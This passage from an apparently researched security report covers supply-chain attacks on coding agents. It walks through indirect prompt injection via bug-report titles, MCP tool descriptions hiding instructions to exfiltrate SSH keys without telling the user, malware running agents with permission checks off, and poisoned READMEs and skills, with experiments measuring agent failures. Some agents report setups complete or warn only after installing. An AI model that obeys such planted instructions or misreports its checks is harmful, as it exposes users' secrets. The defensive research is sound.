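Pezo found two projects that had used the outer package `@solana-launchpad/sdk`. One belonged to a bot called Zora, which wrote on Moltbook, a social network for agents, in January 2026 that it had created a cryptocurrency token and that the package had a function it needed. Its human owner also commented on this on X. If the bot's account is accurate, an agent used the package in its own work, but Pezo does not report how the bot found it.

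The other project was `openpaw-graveyard`, an npm package containing a cryptocurrency trading agent. On 28 February 2026, a commit (a recorded change to the project's files) added `@solana-launchpad/sdk` as a dependency. The commit listed Claude Opus as a co-author.

That is good evidence that Claude helped make the change, but not proof, because anyone can type the co-author line that some coding agents add to a commit description automatically. More importantly, the commit does not show whether Claude searched for a suitable package and chose this one or the developer asked for it by name, whether a person reviewed the change, or who ran the install command. A session log could show this, but Pezo worked from the public repository.

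The title of his report, which describes Claude as adding malware, also leaves out a step. The commit added the outer package, whose own code was clean, and the package manager then fetched the malicious package as a dependency. Claude could have found the malicious code only by inspecting the outer package's dependencies.

Pezo writes that the malicious packages have been more successful at tricking coding agents than people, but two projects are too few to support this, and he gives no figures for human victims. Cases involving agents are also easier to identify, since a person who picks a package unaided does not add a label saying so. He reports that the malware gave the attackers access to users' wallets but describes no loss of funds. He attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, because its targets and server addresses resemble those of the group's earlier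 campaigns.

### Imitations of agent tools and a useful add-on

To reach people who use agents, typosquatters only needed new names to imitate. Socket's February 2026 report *SANDWORM_MODE* describes at least 19 malicious npm packages published from two accounts. Three had names resembling Claude Code and one imitated OpenClaw. Others copied ordinary tools, such as `supports-color`, a library that checks whether a terminal can display colours.

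The malicious code ran when a program imported the package. The imitation of `supports-color` still did the original's job, so programs using it would have worked as expected. On a developer's machine, the code waited 5 to 30 seconds, then collected passwords and access tokens and immediately sent any cryptocurrency keys to the attacker. It unpacked its remaining parts 48 to 96 hours after installation, so a security scanner that runs a new package for a few minutes would have missed most of what the code did. On servers that build and test software automatically, the code skipped both delays.

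The later stage could spread by itself, which makes the program a worm. With a stolen npm token, it listed every package the victim maintained and tried to publish infected versions, starting with the most downloaded. It stopped if npm required a second proof of identity. With a stolen GitHub token, it added an infected package to the victim's projects as a dependency. If a project did not allow direct changes, it proposed the change under a title that looked like routine maintenance.

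It is unclear how much harm the worm did. Socket judged that the attacker was still testing this version. Two features were switched off, one that would rewrite the worm's code to avoid detection and one that would delete the victim's home directory. The configuration also had an option for testing against a registry on the attacker's own computer. npm has since removed the packages.

There is no sign that agents installed these packages. A package whose name resembles Claude Code is most likely to be installed by someone who mistypes the name while trying to install the agent, and who may not have any agent on the machine yet. An agent becomes involved only later, when the worm changes the agent's settings.

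The package `codexui-android` was a working tool, not an imitation. It let people control Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through a web page from another device. It had a public GitHub repository and was under active development. Eriksen, in *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens*, reports 27,000 weekly downloads, and The Hacker News (2026) reports more than 29,000.

The package was harmless for about a month after its release. After that, new versions included code that ran before anything else each time the tool started. The code read the file where Codex stores the user's login tokens and sent the whole file to a server. The server's address began with `sentry`, the name of a widely used error-reporting service that the tool also used for legitimate purposes, so a developer who looked at the network traffic could have mistaken the stolen data for error reports.

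One of the stolen tokens lets whoever holds it get new access to the account, and Eriksen says it does not expire. Uninstalling the package would not have revoked it. The theft had been going on for about a month when he reported it, and The Hacker News wrote that the package was still available.

Checking the source code in the GitHub repository would not have revealed the extra code, which was only ever in the npm package. Like the malicious `eslint-scope` release of 2018, the package would also have passed the three tests that Bagmar and Saraf propose. A month of harmless releases did not protect users either, since anyone who kept the tool up to date received the malicious version.

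The developer also published two Android apps that installed the newest version of `codexui-android` when they started, without a person or an agent choosing the package. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* puts their combined downloads at more than 60,000. The apps looked clean when Google's store checked them before publication because the malicious code arrived only after installation.

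It is not certain who added the code. When Eriksen asked the developer for comment, the developer first claimed to have lost access to the npm account, then replaced that claim with a statement that did not address the findings. If the account was stolen, this was a takeover of a genuine project. However, the server that received the tokens used the name `anyclaw`, which also appears in the code of the developer's two apps, so a stranger acting alone seems less likely.

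### Trusted packages taken over

An attacker who can publish a new version of a popular package does not have to attract users, because projects and machines already install it. In three of the recent takeovers, the package was either an agent tool or one whose users often had agents installed.

#### Nx and the victims' own agents

In August 2025, attackers took over Nx, a tool for building large JavaScript projects, which had 4.6 million weekly downloads at the time (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*).

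The attack began with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, called workflows, for a software project. On 21 August, Nx added a workflow that checked the titles of changes proposed by outsiders. Drawing on the maintainers' advisory, Kurmi (2025) explains in *s1ngularity* that the workflow copied each title into a shell script in a way that let parts of the title run as commands. The workflow had no access to the npm publishing token, but it had permission to start another workflow that did.

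Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* gives the timeline. The security researcher Adnan Khan publicly warned about the weakness the day it appeared. The maintainers tried to remove the workflow the next day, but it remained reachable, probably through an older branch of the project. On 24 August, an attacker used it to obtain the npm token.

The first malicious version appeared at 22:32 UTC on 26 August, and npm removed the affected Nx versions at 02:44, just over four hours later. Kurmi puts the length of the attack at about five hours and 20 minutes, counting until the maintainers revoked the compromised account's access. An install script started the malware, which copied environment variables and the tokens for GitHub and npm, then used the victim's GitHub account to publish them in a new public repository.

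Some victims had not tried to install Nx. When Nx's extension for the code editor VS Code started, it checked the current version of Nx with a command that downloaded and ran the newest release, so opening the editor during those four hours could be enough to run the malware.

The new element was that the malware also looked for three command-line agents, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with its permission checks switched off and asked it to list files that might contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. The malware then uploaded the listed files. It gave the agents instructions directly, as a user would, so no attacker had to trick them with text hidden in a web page or package.

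*s1ngularity's Aftermath* measured how well this worked. Wiz, the cloud security company that published it, had collected the leaked data of more than a thousand victims. About half of the victims had at least one of the three agents installed, though often without working credentials or payment credit. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of Gemini's searches failed because its default settings kept it inside the current project folder. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

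The agents helped to extract files in less than a quarter of cases. The about 20,000 files that Wiz found contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets. The attacker changed the request twice during the attack, apparently to improve it, but one new version presented the search as authorised security testing, which led models to refuse. These results are for the agents of August 2025 and may not apply to current ones.

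The ordinary part of the malware did far more damage. More than 1,700 users had secrets published, and researchers confirmed over 2,000 distinct secrets. Attackers then used the stolen GitHub tokens to make public more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. In a third wave, starting on 31 August, they used two compromised users' accounts to expose over 500 repositories belonging to one organization.

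The damage continued for days after npm removed the package. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of 28 August, more than 24 hours after GitHub took down the repositories that contained them.

#### Cline and the agent that sorted its bug reports

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line program on npm. Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that the program itself was identical to the previous release. The only changes were the new version number and an added install script that also installed OpenClaw.

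The maintainers released a corrected version after about eight hours. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, counts about 4,000 downloads of the compromised version. His company, StepSecurity, had flagged it 14 minutes after publication, so almost all of the exposure period came after the first detection.

Rizwan describes the harm as low, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Likhith considers it dangerous to install on someone's machine without asking, because it can run commands, read files and keep running in the background. He also cites a serious vulnerability, but this affected only versions before 2026.1.29, and the install script specified the newest version, which had probably fixed it. The damage was small because the attacker chose to install OpenClaw, and could just as easily have installed something harmful.

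The weakness that exposed Cline's publishing tokens involved another agent. In December 2025, the maintainers had set up a workflow in which Claude read each new bug report and responded to it. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by filing a report, and Claude had permission to run shell commands. Khan, who had also warned about Nx, describes in *Clinejection* (2026) how an attacker could get from there to the publishing tokens:

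1. The attacker files a report whose title contains instructions to install a package. The workflow puts the title into Claude's prompt, so this is indirect prompt injection.
2. Claude runs the install command. The address appears to belong to Cline's own repository, but leads to a modified copy, and its install script runs the attacker's code.
3. This code fills the project's cache, a shared store of files that workflows reuse, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub then deletes the oldest files to make room.
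4. The code puts altered files in their place, under the names that the nightly release workflow expects.
5. The release workflow loads the altered files that night and runs them. It has access to the publishing tokens, which the attacker's code can now copy.

Cline kept separate tokens for its nightly test versions, but these could also publish the normal ones.

In Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, Claude Opus 4.5 ran the install command every time. This is the clearest evidence in any of these cases of an agent installing an attacker's package, but it comes from a researcher's experiment. Khan found traces of cache tampering in Cline's real release workflow between 31 January and 3 February. He thinks the bug-report agent was the most obvious way in, but could not confirm it. Rizwan's account also describes what an attacker could have done at this stage, without identifying the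 report that started the attack.

Cline had several chances to prevent it. Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January and tried to reach the company several more times before publishing his findings on 9 February. The maintainers removed the workflow within 30 minutes of publication. They also tried to cancel the publishing tokens but deleted the wrong npm token, and the management page they used to check did not show the one that was still active. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials, and he told Cline. The company replied the next day that it had cancelled all the credentials. Six days later, the attacker published version 2.3.0 with the token that was still active.

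#### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs one interface to models from many companies. In 2026, while attackers controlled its releases, it was downloaded more than 119,000 times in under three hours, about 30 times the figure for Cline in less than half the time.

The number of affected machines was probably much lower than the download count, because other packages and automated builds install the library as a dependency, and one project may download it many times a day. The count also does not show whether agents installed any of the copies.

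### Persistence through agents' settings

Removing a malicious package does not undo what its code has already done to the machine. Attackers have long used this to keep their access. The SSH key that PromptMink adds, for example, still works after the package is removed. An agent's settings files give attackers another place to hide, because the harness reads them each time it starts and launches the tools they list.

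SANDWORM_MODE used these settings to install a fake tool. According to Socket, the worm created a hidden folder in the user's home directory and put a small MCP server (a program that offers tools to a model) there. It then added the server to the settings of every supported assistant it found, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf. The new entry had the same format as one added by a user. Raj (2026), in *SANDWORM_MODE*, an analysis for the security company Endor Labs, also found this component.

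When such an assistant starts, its harness runs the server and requests a list of its tools. The server returns a name and a description for each tool, and the harness passes these to the model so that it can choose when to use them. The worm's server offered three tools with ordinary names, such as one for checking code. Their descriptions contained hidden instructions to read the user's SSH keys, cloud passwords and other secrets, pass them to the tool as input, and not mention this to the user. The server saved whatever it received in a folder, and the worm could send it out from there later.

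The worm did not need an agent for this, since its own code ran with the user's permissions and could read the same files. But the false tool would remain after the user deleted the package, and could collect secrets that the user created later. File access by a coding agent also looks normal, so a security program might not flag it. The code shows what the attacker wanted the model to do, but is not evidence that any assistant followed the instructions. A harness that asks before each file access or tool call would have given the user a chance to notice.

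In July 2026, an attack on AsyncAPI, an open-source project for describing how programs exchange messages, used malicious packages that ran their code on import. The code rewrote agents' settings so that opening a folder ran it again. The attack therefore did not depend on a model's cooperation, unlike attacks that put instructions in a tool description, which a model can refuse.

Code that runs on import also works when the user has switched off install scripts. Once it has changed the settings, reinstalling a clean version of the package does not remove the command, which is now in the settings. The user also has to find and remove the changed settings, preferably before reopening the folder.

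## Poisoned setup instructions in a project's own files (2026)

In the campaigns of 2025 and 2026, attackers had to get a malicious package into a registry and then get somebody to install it. They can use a project's setup instructions for the second step, because anyone who can edit the README, the dependency file or the build scripts can influence what a coding agent installs.

Bagmar and Saraf tested this attack in June 2026 with twelve poisoned Python projects and nine combinations of harness and model. Agents almost always noticed a badly misspelled package name, but they often accepted an unfamiliar package server and never refused a package version with a known vulnerability.

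### What the attacker controls

The attacker in this threat model can register packages, run a package server and change a project's files. They might submit a pull request (a proposed edit) to an existing project, copy a project and alter one dependency, or create a new project that looks genuine. They need no access to PyPI's systems or to the developer's machine. The project itself contains no malicious code, only instructions that lead to it.

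Bagmar and Saraf argue that reviewers are likely to accept such edits because an extra index is normal in setup instructions. On GitHub, they found the option in more than 5,500 READMEs and 6,900 `requirements.txt` files, where Python projects list the packages they need. Many of these point to well-known sources such as PyTorch's. They estimate that between one and a few thousand repositories in each ecosystem use a source they would not trust. The counts are rough and include copies of the same project. The researchers did not test whether reviewers would accept a poisoned edit. Their experiment starts when a developer who has copied the project asks an agent to set it up.

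As a precedent, they cite a pull request titled "docs: readme", which an attacker used against Ultralytics in December 2024. Ultralytics publishes a Python package for image recognition that had 8.9 million monthly downloads. The damage came from the name of the pull request's branch, not from the documentation. According to Snyk, the attacker submitted two pull requests, and an automated workflow put their branch names into a shell command, much as the Nx workflow did with titles, so part of each name ran as code.

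The attacker then altered a shared cache used by the release workflow, and the project published two versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. The attacker later uploaded two more malicious versions with a stolen token. PyPI (2024) afterwards advised publishers to check their workflows for insecure triggers and to avoid shared caches when building releases. The attack did not depend on anyone following an instruction in the README, so it is closer to the Nx and Cline attacks than to the ones in the experiment.

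### Twelve projects and nine pairs

Each test project was a working Python project with one attack built in. The setup request covered all dependencies and did not mention security.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, and tested Opus and Sonnet again in Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent. They tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4-mini in Codex CLI. The ninth pair was Cursor on its automatic setting, which chooses a model for each request without disclosing it.

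For five of the scenarios, they used ten different packages and ran each three times, for 30 runs per pair. They ran the other scenarios ten times per pair, and tested one of them with two server addresses. The total was 2,070 runs.

A run counted as caught only if the agent avoided the attack or warned about it before installing anything. A warning after the installation counted as a miss, because an install script would already have run. The researchers checked which packages were in the environment at the end and which commands the agent had run, and read the transcript if this left doubt.

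The scenarios fall into five classes, based on what the researchers tampered with: a package's name, its source, its version, pip's configuration, or a program's output. The table shows the combined results for all nine pairs.

| What the researchers changed | Runs caught | Pairs that caught every run |
|---|---|---|
| Name: obvious misspelling in the README | 268 of 270 | 7 |
| Name: hyphen or dot left out or added | 217 of 270 | 3 |
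| Name: misspelling in the dependency file | 270 of 270 | 9 |
| Name: misspelling with a plausible explanation | 234 of 270 | 6 |
| Name: README and dependency file disagree | 90 of 90 | 9 |
| Name: 377 misspellings in one file | 44 of 90 | 3 |
| Source: extra index that also offers a fake version of a public package | 55 of 90 | 5 |
| Source: extra index on the same machine | 17 of 90 | 1 |
| Source: extra index at an external address | 30 of 90 | 3 |
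| Source: extra index hidden in `requirements.txt` | 25 of 90 | 1 |
| Version: release with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 | 0 |
| Configuration: build file that redirects pip | 30 of 90 | 2 |
| Output: install command in an error message | 90 of 90 | 9 |

The totals depend on which pairs the researchers happened to include, so they are not estimates of how often agents in general would fail.

### Misspelled names

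Agents corrected nearly all obvious misspellings and every misspelling in a dependency file. Typosquatting, which caught thousands of people in 2016, therefore works poorly on these agents. Bagmar and Saraf suggest this is because the models saw many typosquats in security advisories during training, but they did not test that explanation.

Most of the failures involved hyphens and dots. PyPI treats a hyphen, a dot and an underscore as the same character, but a name without a separator is a different name, which somebody else can register and which looks like a normal way to write the real one. Cursor tried to install the wrong package in 28 of 30 runs. In Claude Code, Sonnet did so in 11 runs, Haiku in 7 and Opus in none. Sonnet failed more often than Haiku, the smallest of the three models, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer, although a difference of four runs in 30 could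 be chance.

A short, innocent-sounding explanation next to the misspelled name also helped the attack. Cursor missed 17 of these 30 names, Sonnet in Claude Code missed 12, and Haiku missed 7. The other six pairs missed none.

No packages existed under these names, so the install commands failed. The researchers still counted these runs as misses, because an attacker who had registered the name could have run code. In 68 of the 91 missed runs, the agent warned about the name or corrected it afterwards. Some agents may have noticed the mistake only because the installation failed. If it had succeeded, they would have had less reason to check the name again.

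### Untrusted package sources

The dependency confusion scenario gave the agent a good reason to use an extra index, because the project needed an internal package that only that index offered. The same server also held the fake `pytest` mentioned earlier. In every run that failed, code from both packages ran.

Bagmar and Saraf write that agents missed source attacks almost everywhere, but they call this scenario a partial exception. All five pairs that used Claude Code or Copilot caught the attack in every run, while Codex and Cursor caught it in only 5 of 40 runs. A catch did not always mean the agent was suspicious, because some agents split the installation into several commands to avoid version conflicts, which could keep out the fake `pytest` by accident.

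When the README simply added an extra index on the same machine, only Opus in Claude Code caught it every time. Its transcripts show that it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked the file and found code that collected environment variables with names suggesting passwords or keys. In one of the failed runs, Sonnet never opened the package, and reported that the setup was complete.

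The researchers repeated this test with the same packages at an external web address. Opus in Claude Code and both models in Copilot refused in every run, and the other six pairs installed the package in every run.

An extra index can also be specified in `requirements.txt`, where it does not appear in the install command. Opus in Claude Code caught this in all ten runs, refusing in four and installing only from PyPI in six. GPT-5.3-codex caught it in six runs. Haiku, Cursor, and Sonnet in Copilot never caught it.

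In the most elaborate scenario, a build file pointed pip to a configuration file that added the attacker's package index. The researchers wrote in the README that installing by hand would fail, so that the agent would use the build file. Opus and Sonnet refused in every run in Claude Code, and Opus refused in nine of ten in Copilot. The other six pairs of model and tool caught the attack in 1 of 60 runs. Haiku often quoted the suspicious setting in its answer but mistook the server for part of the company's internal systems.

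### The objection about local servers

In two of these scenarios, the package index was on the developer's own machine. Developers often run one there, for example to mirror PyPI or test their own packages, so an agent that accepts it is not obviously careless. A remote attacker would also need to be running something on the machine already to serve packages from that address.

Bagmar and Saraf partly concede this. They left the scenario with the local extra index out of their tests of security prompts because an agent could reasonably treat the server as a development mirror, but they still use it as their leading example of how much the harness matters. In the scenario's defence, the package was malicious, and Opus showed that an agent could find this out before installing it.

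The external address largely answers the objection, since a developer's own mirror would not be there, and six of the nine pairs still installed the package in all 60 runs. These results are better evidence than those for the local server that agents neglect the source. They may even understate the problem, because the address belonged to a service that creates temporary public links, which is a warning sign. The researchers did not try a domain that resembled the project's name or a company's.

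### The same model in two harnesses

Bagmar and Saraf ran the same model, Opus, on an identical project in Claude Code and in Copilot to separate the harness's effect from the model's. Opus caught the local extra index in all 10 Claude Code runs but only 9 of 30 Copilot runs. If the harness made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 9,000 experiments.

The result was reversed for Sonnet with the external address: it caught the attack in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and in all 10 in Copilot. Neither harness is therefore safer in general, and a company cannot predict a model's behavior in one harness from its record in another.

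The experiment does not establish which features of the harnesses matter. The researchers attribute Opus's better result to Claude Code's requirement for approval before it runs a command, which they think gives the model a moment to act on its doubts. They attribute Sonnet's better result to security guidance in Copilot's system prompt, the standing instructions the harness gives the model.

Their appendix makes the first explanation doubtful. They started each agent from a single command, with nobody able to answer its questions or approve its actions. Copilot ran with a setting that allows every command. The appendix does not explain how Claude Code got permission, but it must have had permission, because Sonnet and Haiku installed packages there. The harnesses also differ in ways that the researchers did not test separately. With Sonnet, for example, Copilot tended to rewrite the dependency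 file before installing, while Claude Code ran the install line from the README.

A later experiment did vary only the approval step. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, compared a harness that asked for approval before each command with one that did not, and used a script to grant every request. Shan counted how often agents, before installing software, opened a file that could help verify it, such as a signature or a provenance attestation (a signed record of which source and build process produced the software). They did so in 3 of 960 trials with approval requests and 6 of 960 without. Opening such a file doesn't mean the agent noticed an attack, and both counts are too small to reveal a modest difference. But they don't support the idea that an approval request by itself makes a model more careful.

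None of this bears on whether a person who reads the request would stop the attack, because neither experiment included one.

### Vulnerable versions and warnings that come too late

An attacker can also leave the package name and source unchanged but specify an old release with a known vulnerability. Bagmar and Saraf listed vulnerable versions of ten popular packages in `requirements.txt`, and all nine pairs installed them in all 270 runs.

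This may not be the same kind of failure. The user had asked for all dependencies, and projects sometimes keep an old version on purpose. A vulnerable release also does harm only if the program uses the faulty part and somebody exploits it, so the developer still has time to upgrade after installing it.

A warning is therefore more useful here than in the other scenarios, even if it comes after the installation. Opus named the vulnerability afterwards in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and in 15 of 30 in Copilot. The other seven pairs of model and tool never mentioned it.

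Agents also often installed first and warned afterwards in the tests of misspelled names, where doing so is more dangerous. Once an install script has copied a developer's keys, a warning can only prompt the developer to replace them. The warning may also make the agent seem careful, although it installed the package before checking it.

In a separate experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to create a new project and install a specific vulnerable version of a package. They tested 20 such versions for each of three package managers, pip (Python), npm (JavaScript) and Cargo (Rust). After installing, npm prints a warning about any known vulnerabilities it finds, but pip and Cargo do not. Opus relayed npm's warning in all 20 cases and GPT-5.5 in only one. Neither model warned about any of the Python or Rust packages.

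Bagmar and Saraf conclude that models fail to warn users partly because the package manager gives no warning. That can't be the whole explanation, since Opus had warned about most of the vulnerable Python packages in the main experiment without help. The difference may be due to the requests, because the agent found the version in a file in the main experiment, whereas here the user asked for it directly.

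Agents also choose old versions without an attacker's help. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 programming tasks that did not mention any dependency. It chose something other than the latest release in 42 of 146 runs. Thirty of these were for GitHub Actions, where no install command looks up the newest version and the model wrote one from memory. In the 21 Python runs it never chose an old version, mainly because it used a command that fetches the latest. An old version is not always vulnerable, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 270 failures. They suggest that agents tend to get a current version when they let the package manager choose, but an attacker can override this by writing a version into the project's files.

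### Install advice in an error message

Every pair refused one of the attacks in every run. For this attack, the researchers had put an error message in the project's source code with a command to install a missing package, which was real but unrelated and available on PyPI. According to the transcripts, the agents noticed that neither the README nor the dependency file listed the package, and that the project already contained the module the program was trying to import.

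Bagmar and Saraf take this as evidence that agents distrust instructions in a program's output but are less wary of the same kind of instruction in a project file. But the message also contradicted the project's files, which may have contributed to the distrust, and an attacker who controls both can make them agree.

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) demonstrated such an attack for 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security project. The repository's setup notes listed a command to run once before using the software. If the agent tried to use the software first, it got an error message containing the same command. Claude Code installed the dependencies, got the error and ran the command. The command started a script that fetched text from a DNS record the attacker controlled and executed it, which gave the attacker remote access to the machine.

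The malicious text was never in the project, and the attacker could change it at any time by editing the record. The command did not install a package, so checking package names, sources and versions would have found nothing wrong. A careful reviewer could still have seen that the script ran whatever the lookup returned, and objected to that without knowing what the text would be. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far when they claim that no scanner or reviewer would ever catch the attack. They describe a single demonstration and do not report how often the attack works.

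### Asking the agent to be careful

Since Opus and Sonnet could recognise some attacks, Bagmar and Saraf tested whether a security instruction would make agents look for them. They tried three instructions on the three Codex models. The first asked the agent to be careful about security, the second told it to verify package names and sources before installing, and the third told it to flag any index outside PyPI.

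Without an instruction, the models caught the index hidden in `requirements.txt` in none of 15 runs. They caught it in 33% of runs with the general instruction, 87% with the second and 93% with the most specific one.

The improvement from the general instruction is doubtful. In the main experiment, the same three models had caught this attack in 9 of 30 runs with no instruction, almost as often as with the general one. The two more specific instructions did much better than either baseline.

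With each of the three instructions, the models still installed vulnerable versions every time. A fourth instruction, to check every listed version for known vulnerabilities, led Sonnet 4.6 to refuse an old version of `urllib3` in all ten runs, compared with two of ten without it. The researchers did not try this instruction on the Codex models, and the vulnerability they tested was several years old, so the model could have known about it from its training data. To catch a week-old vulnerability, the agent would have to consult a database.

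Whoever writes the instruction must therefore think of the right danger in advance, which isn't necessary when asking for a review after the installation. In another test, Sonnet installed the malicious package from the local server in all ten runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review of what it had installed, Sonnet identified the package as malicious each time and recommended removing it. By then the code had already run, because Sonnet had imported the package as a check. The researchers do not report the same review for harmless projects, so it is unclear how many false alarms it would raise.

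They also include a conversation in which a user asked Opus to install `tdqm`, a misspelling of the progress-bar library `tqdm`. Opus installed it. When the user pointed out that it had not verified the package, Opus listed the checks it should have made. `tdqm` was harmless and redirects people to the right package. Models readily agree with such criticism, so the ten reviews are better evidence that Sonnet could have recognised the malicious package earlier.

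### npm and Cargo

The researchers repeated some of the attacks on npm and Cargo with three of the pairs: Opus and Sonnet in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Opus caught a misspelled npm package in every run, while the other two models installed it. On Cargo, all three ended up with the right name, but Sonnet and GPT-5.5 corrected it only after the build failed because the misspelled package did not exist. If an attacker had registered that name, no build failure would have alerted the two models.

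For the source attacks, the researchers set up package servers hosting an altered version of a popular package, whose code ran during installation or building. Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed it from every server without a warning. Opus refused only when the npm server had an external address. In the other npm test and on Cargo, it installed the package and warned afterwards.

Opus in Claude Code, the most careful pair in the study, did worse here than with Python, although Bagmar and Saraf write that this result mirrors the Python one exactly. In the Python test, Opus had refused the local server before installing anything in all ten runs.

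### People and newer models

Bagmar and Saraf did not test any people, so their argument about developers glancing at a command is untested. They acknowledge that developers also miss untrusted sources and vulnerable versions.

The closest evidence comes from *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested READMEs with planted instructions to send a user's private files to an attacker. A commercial agent that operates a computer sent the files in up to 85% of trials. In a separate study, none of the 15 participants noticed the planted instructions, though with so few people the true detection rate could still be one in five. A developer might find a changed package name or server address easier or harder to spot than these instructions. Still, the result gives no reason to think that people read setup instructions carefully.

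The study also used few attack projects. The tests of names and vulnerable versions mostly covered ten packages each, but every other scenario used a single project, so a different server name or a better-written README might change the result. The agents raised no false alarms on harmless projects, but the researchers tested only a few of them.

All the models date from June 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may be more careful. Shan's experiment partly tests this, as it included Claude Sonnet 5 in the main trials and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in a smaller supplement. Shan asked agents to install six research programs from local copies, most of which contained signatures, attestations or similar files. In the main trials, agents opened one of these files before installing in 9 of 1,920 cases, all with Sonnet 5. In the supplement, Fable 5 opened none in 50 trials and GPT-5.6 opened none in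 72.

The agents had less reason for suspicion than in the poisoned projects, because they were installing genuine software from a copy already on the machine. But in some trials Shan signed the files with an identity that did not match the one the project declared, as a forger might. No agent noticed, because none ran a command to check a signature.

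## Skills, instruction files and web documentation written for agents (2026)

Coding agents read READMEs written for people, and developers now also write for agents directly. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md describe how an agent should work in a folder, skills explain how to do one kind of task, and llms.txt files guide language models through a website's documentation.

Such text influences an agent more than an ordinary web page does, partly because of how it reaches the model. The harness loads an instruction file when somebody starts the agent in the folder that contains it. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* that the harness looks for skills that match the user's request and gives the model their documentation without verifying the content. An agent fetches an llms.txt file like any other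 page, but the file comes from the vendor's own website, which is normally the best place to look up an install command.

The purpose of the text also matters. All the agents Bagmar and Saraf tested ignored install advice in an error message, and program output does not normally contain orders. But developers write instruction files and skills to tell agents what to do, and an agent that doubted every line would be of little use to them. Training models to ignore such files therefore cannot solve the problem.

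Skills also stay in use longer than READMEs. A poisoned README affects people who set up that one project, whereas a poisoned skill can affect many tasks in many projects until the user removes it. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes this persistence as the main difference from ordinary prompt injection.

### Malicious code in a skill's examples

SkillsMP, a public marketplace, offers more than 631,000 skills and requires no security review, according to Qu and colleagues. They tested what happens when an agent loads a malicious skill.

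The obvious attack is to add an instruction to the skill telling the agent to run something extra after it finishes the task. This failed in all 1,070 trials in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers' own method instead puts the malicious lines inside an example that the skill presents as the normal way to do the job.

Suppose a skill explains how to extract text from a PDF. Its sample function extracts the text but also sends the machine's environment variables to a server whose name suggests internal monitoring. If the upload fails, the function hides the error and continues. A model that reads this example tends to copy it, because models continue the patterns in their input, and the agent then runs the resulting code. The malicious lines can also be in a configuration template, such as a deployment file that gives a container access to the whole machine.

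Security experts wrote 81 of these skills, and Claude Opus 4.6 generated variations of them to bring the total to 1,070. Almost half attacked the software supply chain, for example by redirecting a package manager. The researchers tested every skill on eight combinations of harness and model, each time with an urgent request to process a file. They recorded whether the agent refused, wrote the malicious code without running it, or ran it. Sonnet 4.6 judged the transcripts, although it was also one of the models tested. Two experts reviewed a tenth of the judgements and mostly agreed with them.

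| Harness and model | Wrote the code only | Ran the code | Technical errors | Ran the code, leaving out errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 14.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 7.2% | 13.3% | 1.5% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.6 | 11.2% | 10.7% | 12.6% | 12.3% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 6.4% | 27.1% | 10.1% | 30.1% |
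| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.5% | 25.5% | 64.5% | 71.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 3.8% | 61.0% | 9.8% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8% | 4.2% | 6.5% | 4.5% |

The paper's summary compares a success rate of 11.6% to 33.5% for poisoned examples with 0% for explicit instructions. The range counts both code that agents ran and code they only wrote, across all eight combinations, whereas the zero counts only code that ran, in one combination. Measured the same way, poisoned examples succeeded in 2.3% of trials (25 trials) and explicit instructions in none. Poisoned examples do work better, but the experiment shows a much smaller advantage than the summary suggests.

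Code that an agent writes but does not run can still do harm later, when the developer runs the program or puts the configuration file on a server. However, every trial began with the skill already in the model's context, so the rates do not account for how likely somebody is to install it.

The last column of the table excludes runs that timed out or failed in a similar way. This makes a large difference for two combinations, in which more than 60% of runs failed. The correction is rough, because the failed runs may have differed from the others.

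As in Bagmar and Saraf's experiment, the harness mattered as much as the model. Sonnet 4.6 ran the malicious code more than four times as often in OpenHands as in Claude Code, and GLM-4.7 ran it eleven times as often. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to Claude Code's layers of security review, which OpenHands lacks. They did not switch those layers off one at a time, so other differences between the harnesses may have contributed.

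Only one of the 1,070 skills worked on all three models in Claude Code. It contained a nine-line script that added an extra index to pip's settings and set pip to trust the index's server without checking its certificate. The models described this as setting up Python. Unlike the extra indexes in Bagmar and Saraf's test projects, this one would apply to all the user's later projects, including those unrelated to the skill, exposing them to dependency confusion.

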